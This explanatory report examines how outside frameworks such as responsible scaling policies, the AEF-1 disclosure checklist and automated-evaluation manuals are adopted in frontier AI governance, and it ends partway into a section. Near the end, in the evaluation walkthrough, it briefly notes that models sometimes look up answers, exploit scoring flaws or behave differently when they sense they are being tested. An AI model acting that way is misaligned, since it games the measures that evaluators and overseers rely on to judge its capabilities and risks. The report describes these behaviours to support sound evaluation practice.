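# How outside frameworks enter professional practice in frontier AI evaluation and governance

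## Outside frameworks, practitioners and degrees of adoption

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build them. The companies test the models before release, partly because a model that is very good at hacking or biology could help someone break into a company or build a weapon. These tests, called evaluations, are structured ways of finding out what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, and what safeguards can stop it from doing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations instead examine the company's safety procedures.

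Much of the guidance for frontier AI evaluation and governance comes from groups that do not build the models: nonprofits, academics, government institutes and standards committees. They write frameworks that set out what to assess, how to assess it and what to do with the result. A framework has no effect until practitioners with release deadlines adopt it, and they adopt frameworks to very different degrees.

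### The people who test and the people who write

Safety teams inside the companies do the testing. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, internal teams typically assess both a model's dangerous capabilities and the mitigations against them. The report adds that outsiders can supplement either assessment where the company thinks it appropriate.

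Third-party evaluators test a developer's models or practices and are not owned by that developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent example, and SecureBio specialises in biology. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

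Governments have their own institutes. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as a network of "AI safety institutes" and has since shifted its focus to the science of evaluation.

A practitioner is anyone in these places whose job is to evaluate, secure or govern AI systems. An outside author writes guidance for work they neither do nor manage, so whether someone is an outsider depends on the work they are writing about. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has released an Engineering Playbook for evaluation work. Its staff write about testing as practitioners, but they are outsiders when they write about how a company should decide on a release.

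The texts take a few forms. A policy template gives a company an outline to fill in. The best known is the responsible scaling policy, which the nonprofit ARC Evals (now METR) proposed in 2023. An evaluation manual explains how to run a test. One example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, scores each answer without direct human judgement. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists the intended readers as third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

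A reporting checklist sets out which of their working conditions evaluators should disclose. The main example is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. The Forum is a network of third-party evaluators. Transluce, a research nonprofit, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. A management standard describes how an organisation should run a process and leaves much of the content to the organisation. Standards for testing can be just as general. NIST, the US standards institute, explained in its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* that the draft would avoid prescribing particular methods because methods are changing too fast. People use a safety case method to build a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

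In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observed that few resources for AI evaluation offer evidence of usability or effectiveness in practice, and set out to design and test a framework of their own. Practitioners are therefore not necessarily at fault when adoption is low, because some frameworks may not be worth adopting.

### A scale of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from citing a framework in a footnote to delaying a release because of it. The six-step scale below separates these meanings. It is a working tool made for this report, not an established measure.

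1. Cited. Someone refers to the text in a document of their own. When NIST circulated its outline, the industry body replied with the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) ("TEVV" covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation). It asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models and pointed NIST to its own technical reports. Citing a text commits nobody to following it, and here the point of the exercise was to get the text changed.

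2. Endorsed. Someone with authority approves of it in public. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, opens with links to posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella in support of embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers with continuing access inside a company. The executives had endorsed the idea. The conditions came afterwards, from the evaluators.

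3. Written into policy. The organisation puts the framework's content into a document that binds its own staff, as Anthropic did when it published a responsible scaling policy.

4. Built into routine work. Staff use the framework as an ordinary part of the job. SecureBio filled in an AEF-1 disclosure after it tested OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to NPR, the disclosure notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days under the standard, that OpenAI agreed to five, and that SecureBio got four.

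5. Allowed to change a decision. A result can delay a release, force a fix or open an investigation. The European Union has written such a power into law. Sixty independent experts sit on the scientific panel of its AI Act, and they can issue an alert about a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert switches on the European Commission's investigative powers, as TNW (2026) reported.

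6. Checked by someone else. A separate party verifies that the adopter did what it claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades such checks on four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of one system (AAL-1) to continuous verification designed to withstand deception (AAL-4). Anthropic moved towards this step in mid-September 2026, when it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have employee-like access. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting its tools to other firms, so this checker has a commercial interest in the company under check.

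The steps do not follow a strict order, and two organisations can be at different steps with the same text. SecureBio had made AEF-1 part of its routine, but OpenAI still gave it only four days, a fifth of the time that the standard describes as often necessary. A checklist used by the weaker party can record a bad condition without fixing it. That record has some value because outsiders would otherwise not know about the four days, but it is worth much less than a better test.

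The steps also differ in how easily outsiders can observe them. Citations, endorsements and policies are public, but routine work and decisions happen inside organisations, and a company that delays a model rarely has to explain which result caused the delay. Anyone who counts adoption from published material will therefore find many examples of the first three steps and far fewer of the rest, regardless of how common each step is.

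### Why organisations adopt the same things

The standard account of how a practice spreads through a field comes from the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983). In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, they argued that competition no longer explains why organisations are so similar. Once a field has formed, people who sensibly try to change their organisations make them more alike. DiMaggio and Powell called the result isomorphism and traced it to three pressures.

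Coercion comes from the law or from a body the organisation depends on. A small bakery adopts a supermarket's hygiene paperwork because the supermarket will not buy its bread otherwise. Imitation comes from uncertainty. A first-time restaurant owner who is unsure what works copies the booking system of the busy place across the street. Professional norms come from shared training and networks. Nurses who learned the same handover routine at college bring it to every ward they join without a manager ordering it.

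Coercive pressure on frontier AI companies to use outside testing is still weak. No law requires them to use third-party evaluators, according to NPR, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it. Imitation should be strong, because DiMaggio and Powell expected technical uncertainty to encourage it, and AI evaluation is very uncertain. Anka Reuel, who studies the subject at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A company that cannot tell which safety process works best has good reason to copy a respectable one. The influence of professional norms is harder to judge in such a young field, but a few dozen organisations whose staff know one another are enough to spread a shared idea of proper practice.

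Later scholars have qualified the theory. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objected that research in this tradition concentrates on institutions becoming more similar and overlooks cases in which they diverge. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, distinguishes the spread of a practice from the similarity that may or may not result, which many empirical studies had treated as the same thing. The distinction applies to safety policies, because companies can publish documents with the same headings and still run very different tests.

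### Decoupling

An older theory addresses that last possibility. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and written goals) from what its people do all day. They argued that organisations often adopt structures because society regards them as proper, whereas conventional theory assumed that structure exists to coordinate the work. They called these socially approved rules "myths", meaning that people take them for granted whether or not they help. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy and resources, which make it more likely to survive.

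General rules fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organisation could refuse the rules, cut itself off from the outside world to follow them rigidly, admit that they do not fit, or promise to reform. Each option would reduce its support or credibility, so it tends instead towards what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling: it keeps the formal structure, lets daily work depart from it, and avoids examining the gap closely. In their everyday example, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", and hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. A hospital can show that a qualified doctor followed an accepted procedure, and whether the patient got better becomes secondary.

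Companies may do the same with voluntary standards. Delmas and Toffel (2008) raised the possibility that firms adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, partly as ceremony. On the scale above, a framework is decoupled when a company has written it into policy but has not changed its routine work or decisions.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. They noted that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. The safety of a frontier model seems closer to the second case. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce and chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that it is hard to say at any given moment whether the evaluations are sufficient. If he is right, decoupling should be common in frontier AI, though this theoretical prediction is not evidence that any particular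 company does it. Meyer and Rowan also thought that a field's output can become easier or harder to judge, so better measurement could make decoupling harder to sustain.

Decoupling does not imply fraud either, since in their account the staff of a decoupled organisation mostly act in good faith and put effort into making things work behind the scenes. A safety team might depart from a written policy because the policy suits last year's models, and do better work as a result. Anyone who finds a gap between text and practice therefore also has to ask which of the two worked better.

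### Authors who change employers

People often move between writing frameworks and working under them, as a recent guide to implementing California's frontier AI law shows. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. The title phrase comes from an earlier outside text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The guide lists thirteen writers and five advisers, and starred notes give new affiliations for six of the eighteen. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on it at Carnegie, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser from the Foundation for American Innovation, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen has moved from Oxford to the California Office of Emergency Services. Two others have joined the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and one has moved to another research institute. Stosz,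 also one of the writers, has no new affiliation listed.

People have also moved from OpenAI to outside organisations. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reported that former OpenAI staff founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to set standards for audits of AI models. Page Hedley, who heads the organisation Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor.

Such moves probably help adoption. AcaWiki's *The iron cage revisited*, a summary of DiMaggio and Powell's argument, says that models of good practice spread through people who change employers and through consultants. Someone who helped draft a recommendation knows its purpose and can fit it to the tools and deadlines of a new workplace. An author who moves to a state office can notice what is missing from a company's filing. This is inference, and the Carnegie moves are too recent to test it. A company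 could also hire a respected author for legitimacy and leave its release process unchanged. Meyer and Rowan similarly remarked that a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner gains prestige, grants and better students but gets less teaching for each dollar.

The moves reduce independence, in part before anyone changes jobs, because a writer or evaluator who hopes to work at a company has a reason to go easy on it. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluation field, has pressed this point hardest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines a company offering an evaluator a job midway through the evaluation, at four times the evaluator's current salary. His earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the names that recur across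 the Forum's member organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and was a founding advisor at Transluce.

Bak-Coleman concludes that the industry has captured these evaluations. Careers and funding show a motive, but establishing capture would require evidence that findings were skewed in a company's favour. The gap he describes in the employment check is a problem either way, because readers of an evaluation would want to know about a pending job offer.

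The usual defence of ties to AI companies is that nobody without them has the expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. METR discloses that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some of the people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. It takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, and says that under its new conflict-of-interest policy it weighs required skills against potential bias.

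Bloomfield is likely right about the supply of experts, at least for now, and a rule barring everyone who has worked in industry would leave few people able to do the tests. Future employment is easier to regulate than past employment, because an evaluator can promise, with no loss of expertise, not to negotiate for a job with a company while testing its model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments, which would make evaluators less financially dependent on any single developer but would not address job offers.

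## How a nonprofit's proposal became company policy

The responsible scaling policy (RSP) has probably shaped company rules more than any other outside framework for frontier AI. ARC Evals, now METR, published its proposal on 26 September 2023. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had a frontier safety policy, which is a published document on how a company tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. But in 2025 companies began to loosen the most demanding part of the idea, the promise to stop building models they could not make safe.

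### What ARC Evals proposed

In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the post that launched the idea, ARC Evals defined an RSP as a statement of how capable a model a developer can handle safely with its current protections. The statement also covers when it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or improving models until the protections catch up. A good RSP would have five components:

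- Limits: which observed capabilities would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe.
- Protections: which safeguards the company needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: how the company will catch early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the company is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot improve quickly.
- Accountability: how the company makes sure it keeps its commitments, lets others check and criticise them, and avoids rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

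ARC Evals gave the example of a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for making a bioweapon. Its developer would need safeguards that stop any user from getting that help, and security good enough to prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Without those safeguards, the developer would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If its security fell short, it would have to guard the weights as well as it could and stop building models with such capabilities until its security improved.

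ARC Evals expected the idea to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger, because they could support it without first settling that argument. People who wanted a moratorium on AI development would get a halt if tests found dangerous capabilities, and people who thought it too early to worry could keep building as long as the tests found nothing. This depended on the evaluations being accurate enough, a condition ARC Evals put in brackets. It conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

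An RSP would also make a company decide which protections to work on first, and it would give everyone practice for later rules. ARC Evals hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong RSP within a few months and that outsiders would then compare and criticise the results. Regulators could eventually draw on the tested procedures and hire the people who had run them.

Some people who were already worried about AI risk disliked the plan. In *Responsible Scaling Policies*, elifland (2023) indexed the argument on the forum LessWrong, where posts from October 2023 included both "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". On 26 October, ARC Evals edited its own post because readers worried that the post would seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. ARC Evals wrote in the edited text that it expected voluntary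 commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs to replace regulation.

### Who wrote Anthropic's policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its post, but Anthropic was already drawing on ARC Evals' work. Anthropic (2023) wrote in that version that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". It also cited emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US.

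ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of RSPs, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. It also said it had been consulting several parties. A footnote there cited discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and Anthropic, so politicians were using the phrase before its inventors had published their full account of it.

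The policy's if-then structure, in which a model's capabilities determine the safeguards the company must have, came from ARC Evals. Anthropic added AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2 and defined ASL-3 as the next level of risk. It promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could scale its models faster than it could comply with the safety procedures for a level.

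Other outsiders contributed to particular parts of the policy. Anthropic consulted researchers who had a report forthcoming from RAND, an American research organisation, when it worked out its security measures. It developed its tests of autonomy with Christiano and ARC Evals. Under those tests, a model that succeeded on half of a list of tasks related to self-replication would count as ASL-3.

ARC Evals was an outsider to some parts of the policy but not others. It wrote about testing as a practitioner, since it ran evaluations itself and had already helped Anthropic test a model for autonomous capabilities. However, it had never had to hold back a product of its own or fund a pause. "Outside-authored" fairly describes the basic idea but overstates ARC Evals' share of the document, because Anthropic set the levels, the schedule and the wording of its own promises.

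The policy content closest to ARC Evals' own research did not last long. The group studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for these capabilities into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically increase safeguards. Anthropic had come to believe that these capabilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3 protection. Of the twelve policies METR later surveyed, only the one from Magic, a coding-model developer, lists autonomous replication by that name among its main threats.

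### From one policy to twelve

LessWrong's index lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework under 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's RSP. Google DeepMind also published a Frontier Safety Framework. In the post introducing version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy had encouraged both companies to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

The timing is consistent with imitation, but also with other explanations. In July 2023, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Anthropic noted that its ASL-2 deployment measures substantially overlapped with them. Companies under the same political pressure might have written similar documents without copying one another.

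Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, according to his own account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei claims that the other companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice because Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give the other companies a false impression of its importance. The account concerns good practices in general, so it shows how an RSP might have spread but not whether it did spread that way.

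The largest expansion came after governments asked for promises. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and mitigating severe risks, and four more joined later. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, which implies that only about five had one when the year began. Few companies had followed the example of Anthropic and OpenAI in its first fifteen months, and the Seoul promise looks like a better explanation for the later policies. METR counted twelve policies in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not yet kept their promise.

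The early adopters kept the if-then structure and changed the thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets excerpts from the policies side by side, including their thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's "High" threshold was a model that gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was a model that could help actors with low to medium resources cause additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with what they could do without generative AI. Meta's was a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. With thresholds this different, two companies could run the same test on the same model, get the same score, and disagree about whether it had crossed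 the threshold.

### Which parts survived the transfer

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies. These elements fit fairly well under the five components of the original 2023 proposal, so METR's counts show roughly which parts of it companies adopted and which they left out.

| Component of 2023 | Element in METR's survey | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
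| Protections | Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Protections | Model weight security | 11 | Naver |
| Evaluation | Timing and frequency | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Evaluation | Capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
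| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| Accountability | Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Companies were most willing to put in writing what they already had other reasons to do. Any company that sells a chatbot needs some control over misuse, and one that has spent heavily on a model wants to protect it from theft. Anthropic's first policy described model weights as core intellectual property. Accountability also appears in all twelve policies, but METR defined it as an intention to set up oversight, which is easy to state.

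The promise to halt development is less common, and capability elicitation is the least common of all. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance, so that a test does not understate what it can do. Without it, a company can set strict thresholds and never find that a model has crossed them, because a weak test makes a dangerous model look harmless. Elicitation is hard to do well even for a company that has promised it. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists the lapses it found in its first year under the RSP, including some evaluations that lacked basic techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities to be low.

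Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon lacks only the conditions for halting development. Cohere has four elements, and its policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. These are real harms, but far from the catastrophes ARC Evals had in mind. Cohere's policy illustrates Boxenbaum's point that a practice can spread without making organisations alike. NVIDIA has conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds, so it is unclear which test result would meet them.

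METR's counts record only whether an element appears in the text, so a vague promise counts as much as a firm one. xAI, for example, gets credit for thresholds that it "may utilize". METR also invented the concept it was counting and may be inclined to find it, but it printed the relevant passages so readers can judge for themselves. Other groups have graded the policies for quality.

Later revisions have made parts of the table outdated. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic can no longer be counted without qualification among the nine companies that would halt deployment or the eight that would halt development. Its elicitation entry is also outdated. Version 2.0 required tests to match the efforts of likely adversaries, while in the current version Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. The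 testing schedule has changed too, and the firmest deadlines are now for published Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. Anthropic still belongs in the counts for deployment mitigations, weight security and accountability.

OpenAI's entries may go the same way. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. Some of OpenAI's changes that summer made its practices stricter, including new monitoring whose overhead Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20% of compute. In September OpenAI applied the "Critical" threshold for the first time, to its Astra model's hacking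 ability, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* ties that designation to stronger safeguards for release. The total of twelve policies is probably a minimum by now, since California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

### What happens when rivals keep going

ARC Evals recognized from the start that a responsible scaling policy (RSP) could make the world more dangerous if careful companies slowed down and careless ones did not. It therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue past its own limits in some scenarios if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also keep working with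 governments on limits for all developers, itself included.

Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. A footnote ruled out releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that other companies had dangerous models too. Meta's policy, which LessWrong's index lists under February 2025, seems looser on this point. A model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to meet its threshold, so on a natural reading, a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below it.

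In April 2025, OpenAI stated explicitly in the second version of its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This clause is milder than ARC Evals' in one way, because OpenAI did not claim a right to proceed when its own scaling was unsafe. But it is easier to trigger, because a single release by a competitor is enough for OpenAI to consider an adjustment, and OpenAI does not have to seek regulation first.

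Anthropic had loosened its own policy in stages before the big revision. Version 1.0 required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. The tests had to leave a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic once finished a round three days late, and found that the three-month rule was leading staff to put frequent tests ahead of better ones. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped the numerical margin, which the science of evaluation could not support. Anthropic seems to have made these changes as it learned to run a procedure that nobody had run before.

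Two changes in 2025 are harder to view charitably. Anthropic may have had good reasons for them, but each loosened a requirement just as it was about to apply. Anthropic had promised to define its ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. In March it withdrew the general commitment to define each level's tests in advance, calling it unnecessary complexity, although it added new thresholds in the same update. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological threat involved large numbers of users. It activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

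Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with its central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

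The remaining pause commitments are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which describes two situations in which the company will delay development or deployment. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and Anthropic will wait until it matches them. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or one that helps to double the pace of AI progress. A model that is only good at helping people make biological weapons does not trigger either commitment,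 although Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections in place for that risk.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Larger laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, no single company could put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels. RAND had described its top security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also told Time that the original policy had fallen behind the technology, Firstpost reported.

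The first reason is that the evaluations did not meet the condition ARC Evals had put in brackets. They were not accurate enough to settle the argument, so the thresholds never persuaded both camps at the same moment, which had been the plan. This seems to me the most serious problem for RSPs in general, because even a company with the best intentions would have run into it.

The collective-action argument is a weaker reason for this change. A developer that pauses alone could hand the lead to the least careful developer, but Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", and ARC Evals had already drafted an exception for it. Under that exception, pausing remains the default and a company must publicly declare any departure from it. Under version 3, the company continues development by default and promises to delay only in the situations listed. ARC Evals had also considered the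 possibility that nobody can yet build the necessary safeguards. It wrote that an RSP might then commit a developer to an indefinite pause, which it saw as the policy's purpose and Anthropic treated as a flaw.

Anthropic kept some of the openness that ARC Evals wanted. If it justifies going ahead by citing the risks that other companies already pose, its Risk Report must compare Anthropic with those competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies. But Anthropic only has to report its efforts to encourage regulation, not exhaust them before going ahead, as ARC Evals would have required.

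Critics took the change as a broken promise. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that it considers reasonable. He gave it credit for admitting this openly and early, rather than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. In a second post, he added that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. This objection holds even if all of Anthropic's reasons are correct, because a company that is right to drop a commitment can still owe something to the people who acted on it.

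Anthropic now sets public goals in place of hard commitments and grades its own progress. It has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early. The goals help push work along inside the company, which Anthropic counts among the successes of the original RSP, but outsiders cannot tell from them when Anthropic would stop development.

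On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called the delays costly and described the six-week postponement as a proactive step, not a response to a particular safety risk. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. The pause supports Anthropic's claim that it would still hold back when it saw fit, but Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long. Under the 2023 policy, a test result would have triggered the pause, and training could not have resumed until the safeguards were ready or closer examination showed that the test was overcautious.

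OpenAI is now asking for rules that would bind its rivals as well. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They argue that shared standards would keep careful companies from being at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says that its recent pause in training hurt it competitively, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

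OpenAI's proposal is close to the industry-wide system that ARC Evals hoped RSPs would lead to, and it has the same weak point. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

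## Evaluation manuals, reporting checklists and shared software

The limits in a responsible scaling policy only work if someone can run a test and trust the result. Several outside bodies have written manuals for this. The manuals start from principles that few people would dispute, such as measuring the right thing, and break them into steps that a tester can follow. Reporting checklists cover what the tester should disclose afterwards. Shared software automates some of the work, so people can use a method without reading the manual.

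### From a question to a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice manual, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The manual is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests that software can score. The Network expects these to be among the first tests that new evaluators run.

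To see how the steps fit together, suppose a developer asks an evaluator whether its new model could help someone with laboratory work in biology. The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test, because comparing two models requires a different test from judging the risk of misuse. In advice summarised by AISI, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, adds that teams with little time or money should work out which decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. In this example, the developer has to decide whether to add safeguards.

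Next the evaluator defines the construct, meaning the ability the test should measure. "Biology skills" is too vague, but "finding the mistake in a written laboratory procedure" is narrow enough to test and makes clear what the test omits, such as steady hands or access to materials. The Network also wants a reason to believe that the test measures this ability. A multiple-choice test, for instance, might partly reward models for ruling out silly answers. Scores from trained biologists on the same questions would help readers tell whether 70% is good or bad.

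The evaluator then looks through public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test questions, and reads some of the questions in each. A benchmark is a poor choice if the best models already get nearly everything right, or if its questions have leaked into training data. Say the evaluator finds a suitable one with 800 questions and private answers.

The next step is the protocol, which covers how to word the prompts, query the model and score its answers. The Network wants the same scoring for every model but is more flexible about prompts. Evaluators should hold the prompt constant if they want to know whether it works better on one model than on another, but if they want to know the most a model can do, they should look for the prompt that suits it, since a bad prompt reveals little about the model's abilities.

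Looking for that prompt is part of capability elicitation, and the Network's most specific advice is about how to avoid accidental cheating while doing it. The evaluator divides the questions into three separate groups. In the example, 4 questions are for early experiments, 596 are for tuning the prompts and settings, and 200 stay untouched until the final run. Tuning a prompt on the final 200 is like coaching a class with the actual exam paper. The Network counts this among the most common and most damaging mistakes in elicitation.

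The evaluator also records settings that can affect the score, including how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, which company's servers ran it, and whether its safeguards were on. Suppose the model gets 140 of the 200 questions right and refuses to answer 20 of the others. It scores 70% overall, but 78% on the questions it answered. The second figure is more relevant to the risk from a user who can get past the refusals.

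The evaluator does a small run first to catch errors before the full one. The evaluator then keeps complete logs of the full run and reads them to find problems. Models sometimes find the answers online or exploit a flaw in the scoring. They may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests they are being tested. Sometimes a server runs a degraded version of the model, so the Network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

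### How much a score of 70% can tell

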